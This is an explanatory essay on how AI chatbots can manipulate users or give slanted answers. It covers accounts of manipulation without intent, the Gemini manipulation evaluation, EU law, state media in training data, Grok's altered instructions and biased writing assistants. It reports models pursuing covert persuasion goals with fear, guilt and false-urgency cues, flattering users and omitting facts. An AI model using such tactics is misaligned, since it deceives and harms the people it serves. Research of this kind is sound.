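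Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has intentions in the everyday sense of states of mind. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by defining a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand the system as carrying out "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They chose this definition to separate systematic behaviour from flukes, and they stress that it implies nothing about minds or moral status.

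They discuss several ways to test for intent of this kind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. This is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can directly observe what it expects or what its goals are. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent suggests testing from the outside whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A researcher could ask the chatbot Leonard's question many times, changing only its instructions. If the chatbot omits the harms of testing when instructed to get bookings but mentions them when instructed to inform, the omission serves the goal of getting bookings.

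This creates a problem for the original argument. If "intention" means a conscious state of mind, the second premise may well be true, but the first premise then amounts to the claim that nothing without a mind can manipulate, which is more or less the argument's conclusion. If it means planning in the functional sense, the first premise is easier to accept, but the second becomes an empirical claim that may be false of some systems.

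### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the first premise. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its means were not chosen to show the other person reasons. He originally called this fault carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many scheme with great care, and he now prefers "indifference". One of his examples is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, so they are not exactly deceiving anyone, but they did not pick the story for the reasons it gives people to believe something.

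Klenk's account does not require a mind, because we can ask why a machine's output has a particular feature. Suppose a developer trains a model for approval by having raters compare two answers to a question like Leonard's. One sets out the benefits and harms of the test and says that the choice depends on how he weighs them. The other says the same but begins by admiring how carefully he has thought about it. If raters usually prefer the second, the model learns to praise people routinely. It does so because raters approved of the praise, whether or not anybody deserved it, so on Klenk's account the praise is manipulative even if no one at the company wanted a flattering chatbot.

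But approval often coincides with good reasons, because raters also prefer answers that are accurate and well explained. Training on approval can therefore teach a model to give reasons. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between the two is a sign of indifference to reasons. By this test, the same answer can be manipulative in its praise and honest in its statistics. However, someone has to decide what the honest answer would have been, which is difficult when experts disagree, as doctors do about prostate testing.

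The usual objection is that indifference is too broad a test for manipulation. A job applicant chooses a suit because it works, not because it reveals reasons to hire them. Songwriters want to move people and mostly don't offer them arguments. All four of the clinic's tactics would also count as manipulation, including the accurate warning, because the clinic chose each one for its effect on bookings. A model that only predicts text never aims to show anyone reasons, so everything it writes might count too.

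Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* considers only influence that is not accidental. That may exclude a plain text predictor whose output happens to sway a reader, but it doesn't exclude the suit or the song. A better repair might be to count indifference as manipulation only where people are entitled to expect reasons, as Leonard is when he asks for advice. This gives sensible verdicts, but it means that indifference alone is no longer enough for manipulation. The account now also depends on expectations, which Cohen lists as a separate criterion.

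Jessica Pepp and her co-authors also want an account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions, and they develop one in *Manipulative Machines*. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case that such an account must handle. Someone triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. If manipulation were simply influence that bypasses reason, with no intention required, it would be hard to explain why this case doesn't count.

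Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the account to cover algorithms like Instagram's but not Daniel's case. The cases differ in at least one relevant way. The person who affected Daniel did not act that way because of the effect on him, whereas a recommendation algorithm keeps showing people certain posts because similar posts have held their attention. The shopkeeper's timer is like the algorithm in this respect. If explaining a behavior by its effects can take the place of intentions, the first premise is false, though it was right to exclude accidents.

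### Who is responsible

Someone may be to blame even if nobody meant to mislead Leonard. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. He adds that people can become less vigilant and defer to a chatbot because it seems to have judgement.

Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making systems safe, even when the systems have intent in the functional sense. A reasonable way to divide the remaining responsibility is to ask who could have foreseen and prevented the influence. The clinic, as the deployer, is plainly responsible for the effects of its own system prompt. If the model flatters people regardless of the prompt, the developer is better placed to notice, since it can test the model before release, and only the developer can retrain it.

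Users can be responsible as well. Suppose a charity volunteer asks a chatbot for a letter that will bring in donations, and it writes one designed to make readers feel guilty. Klenk's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) describes the general risk as unwitting manipulation, in which people with no bad intentions pass on influence that breaks the rules they would want it to follow. The volunteer could have read the letter and changed it, but Leonard, who is also a user, could not have corrected an omission he didn't know about.

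Baron's idea of recklessness is useful for judging developers. A developer that has never looked for manipulation might say it did not know, but one that has measured how often its model manipulates people, and releases it without trying to reduce the rate, has decided how much manipulation is acceptable.

### From a definition to a measurement

What researchers count when they measure manipulation depends on how they define it. Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

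A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by diagramming causes and effects and checking whether any path runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. In approval training, the path might run from a compliment, through the user's good mood, to a high rating. The length of time over which a system maximises reward also matters, because a recommender cannot addict somebody with one video but might with a thousand. An incentive does not prove that manipulation has occurred, since the model may never have learned to act on it. A model can also pick up manipulative habits without such an incentive, by imitating the people whose writing it trained on.

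Researchers can try to measure covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper on the wording of the law, accepts covertness as a good proxy on average but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. The paper also gives intent an important role, because intent separates a systematic pattern from chance.

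*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and measures its effect by how far the person's beliefs shift. A shift alone would be weak evidence of manipulation, because honest arguments also change beliefs. The experiment is more informative because it also tests an interface that discloses manipulative tactics, which should reduce the shift if the influence depends on staying hidden.

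Harm is usually defined by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, say that an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline, and a person's earlier beliefs are a poor one because people often change their minds for the better.

### The Google DeepMind study

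In the largest of these experiments, Google tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It distinguishes process harm, which lies in how someone is influenced, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person comes to believe or do. The measure for process harm is propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and the measure for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change.

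The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictional food supplements. Akbulut and colleagues then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
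- The model had the covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- Participants turned over cards with written arguments and did not talk to a model.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their ratings again and had chances to act on them. For example, they could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment to support a cause or try a supplement. At the end, participants learned that the causes and supplements did not exist.

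To measure propensity, the researchers counted eight cues, in the public policy conversations only: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not.

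Those percentages are per reply, and a conversation contains several replies. If cues fell at random across five replies, about 84% of conversations in the first condition and 37% in the second would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster, so the true figures are likely to be lower. Either way, the experiment compares a higher rate of cues with a lower one, rather than conversations full of manipulation with conversations free of it.

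The cues made less difference to what people believed. The table shows how many of the participants who initially disagreed with the model or the cards ended up agreeing with them.

| Subject | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In public policy, 232 people changed sides and 276 did not when the model had only a covert goal, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.35). When the model was also instructed to use cues, the odds ratio was 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69).

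In public policy, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at changing people's views and getting them to sign a petition, and the versions did not differ significantly on any measure. A rough calculation from the counts puts the gap between the versions at 3 or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 10, so the cues could have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect.

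The results for the other subjects are a reason not to generalise. In finance, 49% of the people who already leaned towards the model's position became much more committed when it had instructions to use cues, against 42% when it did not, a significant difference. In health, the version with those instructions changed significantly more minds than the version without them, which did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they were written as reviews from other people.

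Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, people in India were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to act on them, so a test that measured only beliefs would have missed part of the effect.

After correcting a data-filtering error, the researchers also found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while vilifying an out-group and casting doubt on people's surroundings correlated with more. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the correlations do not establish that the cues caused these differences. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting.

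### What process and outcome tests can miss

A developer that measured only efficacy in public policy would have found little difference between a model instructed to use manipulative tactics and one that wasn't. If it had measured only propensity, it might have considered the model without those instructions fairly safe, even though that model was nearly as persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to test both efficacy and propensity.

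Whether the 8.8% matters depends partly on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it interferes with how people decide, each cue is a process harm even if the person ignores it. Akbulut and colleagues take this view and consider manipulation always harmful to some extent. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it leaves people worse off would care about the cues only as a warning sign, and they were a poor warning sign in public policy.

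Akbulut and colleagues measured outcome harm only indirectly. They could not ethically cause real harm, so they counted changes of belief and small commitments. They call the result persuasive efficacy because honest arguments may have produced some of it. The changes they counted are also not necessarily harmful, since a person who moves money to the stable fund may have made a good decision.

The cards, like the conversations, were one-sided, with arguments chosen to favour one option. The odds ratios therefore compare the effect of a conversation with that of slanted written arguments, not with that of balanced ones.

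This design also leaves out selective omission, the hardest of the clinic's tactics, because every condition gave participants a partial picture and omission is not one of the eight cues. Flattery is not a cue either. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and repeated urging counts only if it adds guilt or false urgency. A model could therefore score zero while withholding facts from Leonard, flattering him, giving him the accurate warning and urging him repeatedly.

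The study does offer some evidence about intent. The researchers also had Gemini talk to participants simulated by a language model. Cues appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's replies when it had a covert goal, and in 1.9% when it was told to help the participant reach a decision. Its tactics changed with its goal, although nobody had asked for them. This is roughly the pattern that would indicate intent under a functional test, though a model could also produce it without planning anything, if it had learned from human writing to associate persuasion with fear and guilt.

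### A model as judge

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the cues in those conversations, after checking its judgments against human labels. It matched outside experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples and ordinary people's labels on 57.3% of a set of difficult cases.

It is hard to tell whether the judge or the ordinary people were wrong, so the second number may be less alarming than it looks. When experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, they agreed with the judge slightly more than with the ordinary people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the ordinary people, both close to chance. If people cannot agree on whether a sentence exaggerates a danger, a judge cannot be made more accurate, because there is no settled answer for it to match.

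The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for these errors to explain, since the same judge scored both conditions. The exact rates are less certain. The 1.9% rate in the simulated conversations suggests that the judge rarely flags ordinary help by mistake, but persuasive writing contains more borderline cases.

Simulated users create further problems. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each held 1,000 four-turn conversations with a user played by GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, reading both the model's replies and the private reasoning it wrote before them. The list of strategies is broader than DeepMind's and includes sycophancy and obfuscation, so it is more likely to catch flattery and perhaps one-sided facts.

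Yue and colleagues found that the simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of about −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is a much cleaner relationship than any DeepMind found with real people. The difference may be partly statistical, because each of the 65 data points is an average over 200 conversations, which smooths out differences between individuals. A simulated user may also give in because people usually do in similar scenes in its training text, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not resist in the complicated ways that people do. Their scores are useful for comparing how models behave, but they are weak evidence of how that behaviour affects people.

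### Three legal standards

Lawmakers face the same choice between process and outcome. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

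*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the Act's text was final, proposed reading the word "purposefully" in a functional sense, so that a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a human does. The final text also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective, so a company cannot escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

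The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026. For the most capable models, the Code treats harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks that developers must assess and reduce. It covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code's duties fall on whoever builds the model, so it would not apply to a clinic that only uses one.

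Sunstein thinks everyone has a moral right not to be manipulated, and he defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He is more cautious about the law, because a general ban would be vague and cover too much ordinary behaviour. He would have the law start with specific practices that resemble theft, such as taking people's money through terms they did not notice. His proposal does not bind companies.

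Applied to the clinic's chatbot, the three standards would probably give these results:

| Standard | One-sided facts | Flattery | Vivid, accurate warning | Urging after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Possibly, if significant harm is likely | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Only as part of a developer's assessment of large-scale risk | Only as part of that assessment | No | Only as part of that assessment |
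| Sunstein's moral right | Yes | Yes, if it tricks him into trusting the advice | Probably not | No, since nothing is hidden |
| Sunstein's starting point for the law | Possibly, if he pays because of the omission | Probably not | No | No |

The one-sided facts are the most likely to break a binding rule, but this would be hard to prove. The blood test itself does little damage. The significant harm would come later, if Leonard had treatment he did not need and it left him incontinent, and his own doctors would have advised him before that treatment. A regulator would also have to show that he would have declined the test if he had known the harms. A transcript of the conversation would not be enough, because everything the chatbot told him is true.

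## How slanted outputs arise and move the people who read them

An output is slanted if it favours one side through what it includes, omits or assumes, or through how it frames the subject, even if each statement in it is true. The clinic arranged for Leonard to get a slanted answer, but a slant can also arise unintentionally. It can come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, its instructions, or the web pages it reads before replying.

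Suppose the resident now asks whether the cycle lane has been a success. A chatbot could slant its answer against the lane without writing anything false. It could select evidence, reporting the three shops that lost trade but not the four that gained it. It could omit context, mentioning that collisions involving cyclists rose by a tenth but not that twice as many people now cycle. It could frame the lane as a question of public money rather than safety. Its default wording, the terms it uses unless someone asks for others, could also favour one side, for instance by always calling the parking spaces "lost" and never "converted".

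Selection and omission overlap, but omission can be harder to spot because the missing fact changes the meaning of the stated one. If collisions rose by a tenth while the number of cyclists doubled, each cyclist's risk nearly halved. A resident who doubts the report about the shops can ask about other shops, but would see no sign that the collision figure is incomplete.

### How much a one-sided list should count

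The chatbot told Leonard about five findings in favour of the blood test, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and left out five against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. Leonard took the five he saw as representative, so his credence that the test was worth having rose from 0.50 to 0.97. The other five would have brought it back to 0.50.

If he knows that the chatbot would show him every favourable finding and no others, the five should not move him at all. The ratios imply that each finding had a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the test is worth having and a 1/3 chance if it is not. Leonard sees five, knows that there are ten, and can work out that the other five were unfavourable. An even split is equally probable either way:

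$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5}{\binom{10}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5} = 1$$

He should also stay at 0.50 if he doesn't know how many findings exist but is sure that anyone could find five on either side, as they could on most subjects people argue about. A one-sided list is evidence only when favourable findings are scarce. Suppose the chatbot lists five favourable findings and stops, so that some of the other five might also be favourable. It could fill such a list 92% of the time if the test is worth having and 21% if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of about 4.3 would take him to 0.81.

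Every answer has to select some evidence and leave out the rest. The selection can be tested for slant by checking whether it leaves a reader roughly where the whole body of evidence would. Polls are judged in a similar way. Nobody calls a poll biased because the pollster interviewed a thousand voters and left out millions, but they would if she had interviewed only people leaving one party's conference. If eight findings favoured the blood test and two did not, all ten would justify odds of 64 to 1, but an answer that gave one finding from each side would leave Leonard at even odds. Lack of space is rarely a good excuse for such an answer, because "Eight of the ten studies favour it" takes only a few words.

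This reply works less well when people dispute which studies belong among the ten. It hardly works for a question like whether teachers should be free to strike, which no findings could settle.

### What models learn from state media

A model trained on web text learns most from whoever publishes a lot of it for free. Governments that control the press can easily do this, because their outlets often charge nothing, repeat official phrases closely, and face little competition from critics silenced by censorship. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) traced this text from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots.

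CulturaX is a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with articles that the government had scripted or that appeared on an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of them.

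To test whether this text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted news from state-controlled outlets had the same effect, but less strongly, so the effect does not come only from training on more Chinese.

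Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that human judges could not tell which language each had come from. The judges found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the two languages' answers about equally often.

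A comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, also found that models' answers in the local language were more favourable, relative to their answers in English, where the press was less free. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation alone does not establish the cause, but together with the training experiment it makes state media a likely one. When Messing (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the comparison on current models, the pattern remained, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

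The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Some developers filter such material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing this for Russian because the state suppresses views that contradict its own, so the text that survives on some topics reflects the law more than what Russians think. Filtering is a decision about which views a model learns from, but leaving the text alone would not have been neutral either, because censors had already removed some views.

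### A lean that nobody asked for

Preference training could add a slant even if no one at the company has a political aim, because raters may prefer answers that match their own outlook or wording. After training, it is hard to tell how much of a model's slant came from the raters and how much from the text used earlier in training.

Whatever its origin, the slant can affect readers. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for courses on the history of minorities. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's summaries were accurate, and in one condition the prompt didn't ask for a political slant. Participants then answered questions on related issues,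 such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When Shu and colleagues instructed the model to write from a liberal point of view, the average rose to 3.67. When they instructed it to write from a conservative one, the average fell to 3.36, mainly because readers who were already conservative moved.

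The shift was small, at a tenth of a point, and the experiment tested only two events, although GPT-4o also framed many similar events in a liberal way. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries leave people with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's do, but not which summaries describe the strike more fairly.

### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Musk has promoted the claim that the country's white minority is the victim of a genocide, which South Africa's government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok first called the claim "highly controversial" and then described what "some argue"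 about attacks on white farmers. Some people do argue this, but the wording presents a false claim as an open dispute.

xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok itself had told users that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the claim, as Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since it may be invented, but the company's statement supports the part about an instruction.

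The episode was probably both deliberate and careless. Somebody chose the topic and the answer, but the answer's appearance under posts about baseball looks like an accident. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that triggered the answer too often. xAI was careless too. In February an employee had altered Grok's instructions without approval to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, so the company had good reason to expect another such change. It promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review only after the May episode.

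xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts. This lets outsiders look for slanted instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the instructions are good or their effects predictable. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic material after a change to its prompt permitted "politically incorrect" claims. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall points out that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, so a loosely worded instruction can do much more than its author intended.

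People noticed the May instruction quickly because it was so clumsy. If it had taken effect only when someone asked about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

### Pages the model reads before it answers

When a chatbot searches the web, the evidence it uses depends partly on which results the search engine returns. Biased search results can also influence people directly. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, participants searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be, and the number who held the view the results favoured rose from 135 to 159.

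A model that reads such results may pass the bias on without showing the reader what else was available. The available pages can favor one side even if nobody rigs the ranking. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrates on Ukraine. A chatbot searching for English pages about a third country is therefore probably more likely to find a Russian state account than a Ukrainian one.

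Summarising a page can also weaken its slant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. Of the summaries of ideologically slanted articles, 30.8% were more neutral than the article, while only 2.6% of the summaries of articles without a slant introduced one.

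The browsers toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6% of articles critical of them. Among the original articles that took a side on the party, critical ones outnumbered favourable ones by about 5 to 1. Among those that kept their stance after summarising, the ratio would be about 6.6 to 1. So most of the changes could make individual articles more neutral while the news as a whole became more one-sided.

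Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how the articles express their stances rather than a bias in the browsers. For instance, favourable articles might rely on warm adjectives that summaries drop, while critical ones report damaging facts that summaries keep. This would make the browsers' summaries easier to defend, but readers would still see the same thing.

### Rival meanings of neutral

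A summary that leaves out the anger in an angry column is more neutral in tone but less faithful to the column. "Neutral" has several such meanings, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not another. Suppose that eight of ten studies favour a town's cycle lane, and a resident asks whether the town should keep it.

| Meaning of "neutral" | What the chatbot would do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
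| Taking no side | Decline to say whether the town should keep the lane | Can withhold a well-supported answer |
| Equal treatment | Make the case for removing the lane as fully as the case for keeping it | Can make a weak case look strong |
| Proportion to the evidence | Report that eight of ten studies favour the lane | Someone must choose the studies, and they cannot settle questions of value |
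| Faithfulness to a source | Summarise a hostile column as hostile | Passes on the column's slant |
| The middle of public opinion | Give an answer halfway between the views residents hold | Changes with opinion even if the evidence does not |

Developers tend to want their models to meet several standards at once. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people who ask its Claude models about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" answers, but accuracy and balance can conflict when the evidence favors one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

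Anthropic mainly tests for equal treatment. Its "paired prompts" method makes requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A tester might ask for one essay on why the town should keep the lane and another on why it should remove it. A second model then grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and how often the tested model refuses. This method is good at catching a model that writes three pages for one side and a paragraph for the other. It could miss the clinic's chatbot, which might write excellent essays on both sides when asked but tell Leonard only about the benefits when he asks an open question.

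The grader also has to apply the intended definition of neutrality. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic repeats part of its test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such a response meets the "taking no side" standard but fails the equal-treatment standard. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than earlier OpenAI models in the company's own tests. Until developers share a definition, a model's good score on its developer's test is weak evidence of how it would do on another company's.

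Some researchers give models a political questionnaire instead. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale, to check three versions of GPT-3.5, one instructed to be liberal, one instructed to be conservative and one given neither instruction. The uninstructed version scored in the centre and refused to take a position on 76% of the questions. Yet when people discussed multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, with this "neutral" version, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to the liberal position. The model may have had a political lean that the questionnaire didn't detect, or people may have liked these policies once they knew what they were.

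### What slanted answers do to opinions and budgets

Fisher and colleagues built the three versions to see how a political slant affects people who do not know about it. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to the liberal, conservative or neutral version. Participants did two tasks in random order. In one, they discussed two obscure political topics with the model. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after the model commented on it.

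The conservative version made both Democrats and Republicans less supportive of the liberal topics. Democrats who talked to it had about four times the odds of shifting further in the conservative direction as Democrats who talked to the neutral version. In the budget task, Democrats advised by the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and gave veterans 5.5 points more (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans advised by the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

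The versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques. All of them often appealed to values and authority, for example. Their framing did differ, with the conservative version writing more about security and safety and the liberal version more about fairness and equality. A test that counts manipulative phrases, like the one in the Google DeepMind study of Gemini, could therefore miss this kind of influence.

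Of these participants, 48% asked the model for its opinion on the budget. Someone using a search engine may not want an opinion at all. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

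Summaries stressing benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and those stressing harms by 0.27, each in the direction of the summary. Summaries stressing harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but summaries stressing benefits had effects on these measures too small to distinguish from zero. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle further changed attitudes but not intentions or policy views.

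Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. Both results make sense if readers treat a summary as a fair sample of what a longer search would find. People who know the subject can fill in some of the evidence the summary leaves out.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI system can also influence people by suggesting text as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and hidden instructions made it either favour or criticise social media.

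People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any of the assistant's text, so they had not simply let it write for them. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

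Only 10% of participants whose own view matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. A weakness of the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier opinions only after they had finished writing, when the assistant might already have changed what they remembered thinking.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position afterwards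 than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that people were responding to more than the information in the suggestions.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was self-selected. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably started further than average from the assistant's position. If so, the comparison with the control group understates how far they moved.

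The second experiment avoided the weakness of the 2023 study by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Unlike those who wrote alone, people who used the assistant again moved towards its position. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

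The experiments could not establish why writing with the assistant had this effect. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or the suggestions may have made them think more about one side's arguments and less about the other's. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers some support for this last explanation. It finds that people writing with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging and elaborating the assistant's suggestions. They may therefore never think of counterarguments they would have remembered when writing alone.

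### Why warnings did not help

Williams-Ceci and her co-authors expected people to resist the slant if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, a co-author, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

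Fisher and colleagues found something similar, though their evidence is weaker. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased version recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it reduced its influence. But people who notice bias may differ from others in many ways, and the groups were small. In one comparison, participants who said they knew more about AI changed their views somewhat less. Fisher and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people about AI, but a single correlation is weak support for an education programme.

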